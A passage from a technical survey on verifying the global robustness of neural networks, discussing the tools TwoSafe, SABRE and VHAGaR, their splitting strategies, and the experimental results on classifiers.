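The successful version gives the two inputs a shared part of size 0.45 and gives each a private part of size 0.05. The point p = 0.5 + 0.45a then lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Each input is within 0.05 of p, so it stays in [0, 1], and the two inputs are at most 0.1 apart. Conversely, every pair in the domain that is at most 0.1 apart has such a point. The midpoint works if it lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and otherwise the nearer of those two values works. For the pair (0, 0.04), for example, p = 0.05 is within 0.05 of both inputs.

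Athavale and colleagues call this a differential halo zonotope, because the private parts form a halo around each shared point. For an interval with half-width R, the shared part has size R − δ/2 and each private part has size δ/2. An input with several coordinates has one such encoding for each coordinate. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the proof of exactness.

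The encoding is also a valid input generator, since it maps a box of three numbers to exactly the pairs we want to compare. Unlike the generator in the worked example, it needs no clipping and therefore no ReLUs.

### Checking confidence with a linear program

At the output layer, TwoSafe has a zonotope for each run and one for the difference. To check robustness, it takes every ordered pair of different classes j and k and asks a linear solver whether the unknowns can take values such that:

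- in the first run, class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ))
- in the second run, class k leads every other class by at least the same amount, for the symmetric definition, or merely has the highest score, for the asymmetric one
- subtracting the second run's scores from the first run's gives the values in the difference zonotope.

If this is impossible for every pair of classes, the property holds. With five classes, checking this takes up to 20 linear programs. If the solver finds a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs. If this confirms a violation, the search ends. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem.

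Every input with confidence above τ has the required lead, so the check can't miss a violation. With more than two classes, the check may be stricter than necessary. With five classes, for example, an input with the required lead can have a confidence as low as 0.69 at τ = 0.9, and as low as 0.96 at τ = 0.99. The gap between τ and this lowest confidence shrinks as τ approaches 1, whereas the earlier method based on Marabou had the same maximum error at every threshold.

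The required lead also makes the difference zonotope useful. Suppose the verifier has shown that the lead of "dog" over "cat" changes by at most 1.5 between close inputs. At τ = 0.9, a confident "dog" prediction has a lead of at least 2.2, so at least 0.7 remains in the second run, which proves the asymmetric property for this pair of classes. At τ = 0.7, the lead may be only 0.85, so the bound no longer rules out a change to "cat". The symmetric property still holds, because "cat" would have to lead by at least 0.85 in the second run, and that requires a change of at least 1.7, which is more than 1.5.

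Without a confidence threshold, the first run's top class can lead by an arbitrarily small margin, so even a tight bound on the difference can't rule out a change of class. Teuber and colleagues observed this effect when comparing networks with VeryDiff. Tracking the difference slowed the tool when the two networks had to agree on every input, but made some checks up to 677 times faster when they only had to agree on inputs that the original network classified with confidence of at least 0.99.

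### Pairs that straddle a cut

When the linear programs are inconclusive, TwoSafe has to divide the problem. Splitting the input interval and analysing only the pairs within each part would be unsound, because it would miss pairs whose inputs fall in different parts. If [0, 1] were cut at 0.5, for example, neither half would contain both inputs of the pair (0.45, 0.52), although they are only 0.07 apart.

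Such pairs are often the ones that matter. On [0, 1], the boundary between the example network's two classes is exactly at 0.5, so each half contains only one class apart from that point. A verifier that split both inputs' ranges there and checked each half separately would find almost no pairs that change class, because those pairs all have inputs on opposite sides of the split or one input on it.

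TwoSafe splits the unknowns instead of the inputs. Cutting the shared unknown a at 0 gives one case with a in [−1, 0] and another with a in [0, 1]. The private parts keep their size, so each input ranges over [0, 0.55] in the first case and [0.45, 1] in the second. The pair (0.45, 0.52) belongs to the first case, for example with p = 0.48. Every pair in the original zonotope has a value of a, so it belongs to at least one case. The cases overlap slightly, so the verifier repeats a little work.

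TwoSafe can also split the private unknowns. It estimates how much each unknown influences the outputs and splits the most influential one.

The composed network from the reduction theorem avoids the problem differently. Its input box covers both x and a shift t, so x + t can still fall on the other side of a cut through the range of x.

### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of 2 hours per query and 32 GB of memory:

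- a bar exam predictor with 4 inputs, 7 ReLUs and 2 classes
- a particle classifier for CERN's Large Hadron Collider with 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs and 5 classes
- an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 classes
- an activity classifier with 561 sensor inputs, 500 ReLUs and 6 classes, which recognises whether a person is walking or standing, for example.

| Network | δ | τ | Asymmetric definition | Symmetric definition |
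|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1 second | Proved, 2 seconds |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved, 58 seconds |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 seconds | Proved, 38 seconds |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 2 seconds | Proved, 5 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved, 115 minutes |
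| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 112 minutes | Proved, 106 minutes |
| Collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 3 minutes | Proved, 2 minutes |
| Activity | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | Proved, 1–2 seconds | Proved, 6–12 seconds |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 seconds |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Timeout |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
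| Activity | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved, 11 seconds |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 3 seconds | Proved, 7 seconds |

The Marabou-based method could verify only the bar exam network. It timed out, ran out of memory or reported false alarms on the other three.

The collision-avoidance proofs don't cover most of the situations the network is meant to handle. Two of its five inputs range over an interval of length 1 after scaling, but the other three are restricted to intervals between 0.05 and 0.08 wide. These proofs may also be vacuous, as mentioned earlier. For the other three networks, the proofs cover the whole scaled input box.

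The activity classifier is the largest network in the table but was among the quickest to verify, and TwoSafe proved all its properties without splitting. It was trained with L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards 0. Earlier work had found that this makes networks easier to verify, so the result is weak evidence that TwoSafe could handle an ordinarily trained network with 500 ReLUs. The particle classifier has far fewer ReLUs, but TwoSafe couldn't settle its robustness at τ = 0.7.

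The distances are small too. For the activity classifier, δ = 0.01 lets each sensor value change by 1/200 of its range. For the particle classifier, δ = 0.001 is 1/1000 of the range.

We can also infer some results that TwoSafe didn't reach. The counterexample for the activity classifier at τ = 0.6 is a pair of inputs within 0.01 of each other that the classifier puts in different classes, both with confidence above 0.6. This pair violates the asymmetric definition too, so we know the answer to the query that ran out of memory. By the halfway argument, the asymmetric definition must fail even at a distance of 0.005. It holds at 0.001, so the largest safe distance at this threshold is between 0.001 and 0.005.

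In the same way, every proof of the asymmetric definition also proves the symmetric one. On the particle classifier at τ = 0.9, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric definition in 0.7 seconds, then took 38 seconds to prove the weaker, symmetric definition separately. A developer who needs only the symmetric guarantee may save time by trying the asymmetric query first.

A lower threshold includes more inputs, which makes the guarantee more useful but harder to prove. For the symmetric definition on the collision-avoidance network, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6.

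## Splitting into cases and exact answers

Branch and bound also works for requirements that compare two runs. The verifier can split on the range of an input, on the sign of the value entering a neuron in one run, or on which run has the larger value entering a neuron (called splitting on a relational neuron).

### Three kinds of split

For inputs within 0.1 of each other, interval bounds on the differences put the example network's maximum output change at 0.2, twice the true value.

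Suppose the verifier splits on which input is larger. If x ≥ x′, the difference x − x′ lies in [0, 0.1]. The first ReLU receives x, so its outputs differ by an amount in [0, 0.1]. The second receives −x, so its outputs differ by an amount in [−0.1, 0]. The sum of these differences lies in [−0.1, 0.1], which is the exact range. The case x ≤ x′ is symmetric, so two cases are enough.

Splitting on the sign of x works less well. In this network, it both divides the input range and splits on the first neuron in one of the two runs. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU's difference still lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and the second's lies in [−0.1, 0] because x′ may be slightly negative. The lower bound on their sum is therefore still −0.2. The verifier also has to split on the sign of x′, which makes four cases.

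RaVeN's linear bounds need no split for this network, but on larger networks they leave errors that splitting can reduce. For a network with K ReLUs, the three kinds of split compare as follows:

| Split on | Effect | Maximum number of cases | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of an input | Narrows the ranges throughout the network | No fixed limit | Only if the requirement holds with some margin |
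| The sign at one neuron in one run | Makes that ReLU exact in that run | 2²ᴷ | Yes |
| The sign of a relational neuron | Fixes which run has the larger value there | 2ᴷ | No |

Input splits work with any activation function and suit networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance. But for a digit image with 784 pixels, splitting each pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. TwoSafe uses a variant of input splitting that splits on generators.

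### Requirements without a margin

Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds cause a particular difficulty for input splits, because their satisfaction functions are exactly 0 whenever the two inputs coincide.

Take ReLU(x), which is half of the example network and is monotone. If the larger input is x + t with t ≥ 0, the satisfaction function is

S = ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(x),

and its minimum is 0. Now consider the box with x in [−r, r] and t in [0, r]. At x = t = 0, the linear upper bound on ReLU(x) is r/2 and the lower bound on ReLU(x + t) is 0. The verifier therefore can't rule out S = −r/2. For r = 0.1 this is −0.05, and for r = 0.001 it is −0.0005. The bound gets closer to 0 as the box shrinks but stays negative.

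Cutting the range at x = 0 would solve the problem here. But if the neuron switched at 1/3, repeated halving of [−1, 1] would never produce a cut at that point. With several inputs, a neuron usually switches along a slanted surface, and the sides of boxes can't line up with it.

The same happens with the Lipschitz requirement K|x − x′| − |y − y′| ≥ 0. If both inputs of the example network lie in [−r, r], the linear bounds allow outputs of r and 0 at x = x′ = 0, which would make the satisfaction function −r. A larger K doesn't help, because it multiplies a distance of 0. Boxes can fail even where the network is linear, because the ReLUs that compute |y − y′| also switch when the outputs are equal.

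Bounded output change doesn't have this problem when ε is larger than necessary. In the worked example with ε = 0.15, the satisfaction function is never below 0.05, so verification succeeds once the boxes are small enough. Dependency fairness can have a similar problem at the decision boundary, where the scores for approval and rejection tie in every copy.

An engineer could create a margin by allowing the output to fall by 0.0001. For ReLU(x), boxes around the switching point would then have to be less than 0.0004 wide. With five inputs between 0 and 1, a neuron may switch along a four-dimensional surface that spans the domain, and covering that surface would take about 2,500⁴, or 4 × 10¹³, boxes this narrow.

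Splitting on neurons avoids the problem because every ReLU becomes exact. For ReLU(x), the possible cases are:

- If both inputs are non-negative, S = t.
- If both are negative, S = 0.
- If x is negative and x + t is not, S = x + t.

All three are non-negative under the conditions that define them.

The difference bounds also avoid the problem if they are proportional to the difference between the inputs. For ReLU(x), the order of the inputs is known, so S lies between 0 and t and no split is needed. For the Lipschitz bound of the example network, we split on the sign of d = x − x′. If d ≥ 0, the two ReLUs' differences lie in [0, d] and [−d, 0], so the outputs differ by at most d. The case d < 0 is symmetric, which proves K = 1.

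Working with the derivative also avoids the problem because it removes the second input. The slope of ReLU(x) is 0 or 1, so it is never negative.

### SABRE

Fukuda and colleagues built a verifier, SABRE, that splits only on relational neurons. It first runs RaVeN. If RaVeN is inconclusive, SABRE chooses a relational neuron and splits into two cases, one where the difference before the ReLU is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. In each case, a linear solver bounds the output difference from above and below. If the bounds are still too loose and the solver's candidate counterexample is a false alarm, SABRE splits again.

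In a tiny network from the paper, splitting on a neuron in one run bounds the output difference within [−0.15, 0.15]. Splitting on the corresponding relational neuron gives a tighter bound of [−0.067, 0.15].

The choice of which neuron to split on matters, but solving a linear program for every candidate would take too long. SABRE therefore uses the dual problem, which gives each constraint a multiplier that measures how strongly the constraint affects the result. A single backward pass through the network finds suitable multipliers and turns the bound into a sum with separate terms for each neuron. For every candidate, SABRE recalculates that neuron's terms as if the split had already happened and estimates how much the bound would improve. It then splits on the neuron with the highest estimate.

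For example, the two lines that bound the difference in a ReLU's output have offsets of 0.05 when the difference before the ReLU ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A split removes these offsets, so the estimated improvement is 0.05 for each ReLU in the example network, but the real improvement is 0 because the linear bound was already exact. The estimate is quick to compute but can be wrong because it leaves out the split's effect on other parts of the sum.

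Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with three other methods. Two of them split on neurons in a single run; the first scores neurons without considering differences, and the second uses SABRE's dual problem. The third chooses relational neurons at random. All four methods start with RaVeN, so the last four columns count only the additional problems solved.

| Networks | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Single-run splits, ordinary scores | Single-run splits, dual scores | Random relational splits |
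|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | 116 |

SABRE raises the number of solved problems from 115 to 319 (39% of the total). The time limits were 7 minutes for collision avoidance, 10 minutes for digits, and between 30 minutes and 2 hours for the other networks. On collision-avoidance problems that at least one of the splitting methods solved, SABRE took 144 seconds on average, compared with 368 for single-run splits with ordinary scores. On the fully connected digit network, the averages were 184 and 475 seconds. These averages count a timeout as the full time limit.

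The exception is CIFAR-10, where single-run splits did better overall. They solved 16 additional problems to SABRE's 5 at an input distance of 1/256, but 4 to SABRE's 8 at 3/256. When the inputs are very close, the offsets that a relational split removes are already small. The CIFAR-10 network also has many undecided ReLUs, so each split improves only a small part of the bound.

In a separate test, Fukuda and colleagues searched for the largest input distance each method could certify. For many problems on collision avoidance and on the fully connected digit network, SABRE certified a positive distance where the other methods certified none.

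SABRE remains incomplete because the sign of a difference doesn't determine which ReLUs are active. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, for x in [−1, 1], always outputs 0. If x exceeds a second input x′ by 0.1, the linear constraints still allow the first ReLU's output to change by 0.1 and the second's by 0. SABRE therefore can't prove that the network's outputs differ by less than 0.1, even after splitting on both relational neurons. Splitting on the signs of x and x′ would be enough to prove it. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split, but leave open how to choose between them.

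### Exact confidence thresholds

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the minimal globally robust bound for a class, which is the smallest lead its score needs over the next highest so that no permitted change to any input can alter the classification.

Suppose the example network's score for "far from zero" is |x| and its score for "near zero" is always 0.5. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.1 can move it from 0.6, where the lead is 0.1, to 0.5, where the scores tie. No input with a larger lead can reach the boundary, so the minimal bound is just above 0.1.

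A solver can't directly handle a condition on every input and every change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, therefore searches for the largest lead that a permitted change can overcome. A mixed-integer program can do this search because it needs to find only one input and one change.

The program contains two copies of the network and gives each ReLU a switch a, which is 0 or 1. If the value p entering the ReLU lies between l and u, the constraints on its output q are

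q ≥ 0, q ≥ p, q ≤ ua, q ≤ p − l(1 − a).

The constraints force q = p when a = 1 and q = 0 when a = 0. The first copy of the network must favor the original class by the required margin, and the second copy must choose another class. VHAGaR solves one program for each target class.

The search can stop at any time with a valid interval. Every attack the solver finds raises the lower end, and every set of cases it rules out can reduce the upper end.

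#### Dependencies and attacks

VHAGaR reduces the search by working out how the two runs must be related. Suppose the permitted change blackens one pixel. A neuron that doesn't receive this pixel has the same value in both runs, so one switch can serve for both. A neuron that receives it with a positive weight can't have a higher value in the second run, so if it is active there, it was also active in the first. VHAGaR carries these relations forward through the layers. In the paper's small example, they remove three of the 12 switches. The relations hold for every permitted pair, so adding them doesn't exclude any real attack.

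It also runs an attack algorithm before the solver finishes. The algorithm starts with up to 10,000 inputs of the chosen class, some from the dataset and some random. It then adjusts each input together with the change made to it, searching for the largest lead that a change can still overcome. The best attack lets the solver ignore all inputs with smaller leads. If a neuron is active in more than 95% of the successful attacks, the solver also starts with that neuron's switch set to 1.

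Together, these additions made the search 78.6 times faster on average than the mixed-integer program alone. For a black 3 × 3 square on a digit network with 550 neurons, VHAGaR found the exact bound in 0.9 minutes, while the mixed-integer program alone still had a wide interval around the bound after three hours. Most of the gain came from the dependencies, since adding the attack made the search only 1.7 times faster.

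#### Results on image classifiers

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on images of digits and clothing and on CIFAR-10 images. They allowed small changes to every pixel, changes in brightness and contrast, added black squares, arbitrary changes within a patch, shifts and rotations. They limited each search to three hours.

The table gives some of their results, averaged over pairs of classes. It shows leads as percentages of the largest lead any possible input can have.

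| Network | Permitted change | Minimal safe lead | Largest lead in the dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 neurons | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 4 minutes |
| Digits, 100 neurons | Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 24 seconds |
| Digits, 550 neurons | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 3 hours |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 5 minutes |
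| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Black 5 × 5 square near the centre | 18–19% | 42% | 2 minutes |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 99% | 42% | 4 minutes |
| Clothing, 550 neurons | Brightness by up to 0.1 | 17–52% | 46% | 2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | 5 × 5 patch near the centre | 29–34% | 43% | 35 minutes |

VHAGaR often finds an exact or nearly exact answer, even though these networks are much larger than the ones Reluplex could check globally. Larger networks don't always take longer, since the digit network with 2,077 neurons took far less time than the one with 550 for the same change.

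An exact threshold can be too high to be useful. The largest digit network needs a lead of 99% to be safe from small shifts, but its lead on the dataset's images is at most 42%, so the guarantee covers none of them. The threshold also has to cover images of static, which may be much easier to attack than digits. For the same network and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the threshold is 25%, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen got 12% when they estimated it from 70,000 dataset images.

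The separate results for each target class are more informative. On the 550-neuron digit network, a black 5 × 5 square can't turn a 5 into a 4 if the 5 leads by more than 2 points, but the lead must exceed 13 points to rule out a change to 0. A developer can use such differences to decide which misclassifications need additional safeguards.

For comparison, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended Marabou with a binary search over the lead. VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster on average, and its intervals averaged 1.9 points wide, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. All of Marabou's reported upper bounds were above 100% of the largest possible lead, so on average they guaranteed nothing about any input.

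### Later exact methods

*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) applies similar methods to privacy. It compares a network with the networks that the same training would have produced without one person's data. If all these networks give an input the same class, the answer doesn't reveal whether any one person's data was used. The paper's tool, LUCID, finds the largest lead (the gap between the top two class scores) at which two of the networks can disagree, and adds noise only to answers whose lead is no larger.

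Thousands of networks are too many to check separately, so LUCID first replaces each weight with an interval that covers its value in all of them. If the bound is too loose, LUCID splits the set of networks into groups with similar weights. It also bounds the difference between matching neurons. Where this difference is small, LUCID keeps one copy exact and uses linear bounds for the other, which removes a switch from the program. On four datasets, this protected every individual in the training data with an average accuracy loss of 1.4%, whereas established private training methods lost 12.7%. The established methods give a broader guarantee that doesn't depend on a particular dataset.

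LUCID runs different networks on the same input, so it doesn't verify global robustness. But its treatment of matching neurons could also help with two runs of one network, where close inputs often produce similar values.

The meaning of "global" varies among other exact methods. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound to find a value within a chosen tolerance of the global optimum, so "global" describes the solution of the optimisation problem, not the range of inputs. In MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example for its 2026 software, "global" refers to the inputs, because the example checks a collision-avoidance network across its entire operating domain.

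### The worst case and activation patterns

For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, considering two runs instead of one raises the maximum number of combinations of active and inactive neurons from about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

The second run makes less difference to the theoretical complexity. If someone guesses the correct signs for both runs, the remaining problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Finding a violation of a two-run requirement made of linear inequalities is therefore in NP, just as for one run. It is also NP-hard in general, since it includes checking Lipschitz bounds, which is NP-hard.

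Boetius and Leue explain that verifiers may do better in practice because networks use only a small fraction of the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. This is certainly true of networks with few inputs. In a network with five inputs and one layer of 100 ReLUs, each neuron switches along a flat surface, and 100 such surfaces divide the input space into at most about 79 million regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations. But this limit follows from geometry, so it applies to untrained networks too. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the same formula allows all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

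Fukuda and colleagues give some evidence for larger inputs. They counted the ReLUs whose sign their bounds couldn't determine, out of 2,068 in two copies of a network. On average, 17 were undecided when an eighth of the input values could vary, and 406 when all of them could. Seventeen undecided ReLUs allow about 131,000 combinations of signs, and 406 allow about 10¹²². These averages are for small boxes around individual images, and the number would probably be much higher on the whole domain.

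These counts are upper limits, because loose bounds can leave a neuron undecided when tighter ones would settle it, and many combinations of undecided neurons may be impossible. A verifier also doesn't have to check every possible combination separately, since one case can cover an enormous number of them. On the problems SABRE solved after RaVeN had failed, it examined between 24 and 116 cases on average, depending on the network.

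The experiments more directly support another explanation, that two related runs have much in common. VHAGaR's dependencies speed things up because they relate the runs to each other, and they would help even if a single run could use every combination. To test Boetius and Leue's explanation, researchers would have to count the combinations that occur in trained networks and in untrained networks of the same shape, then compare the counts.
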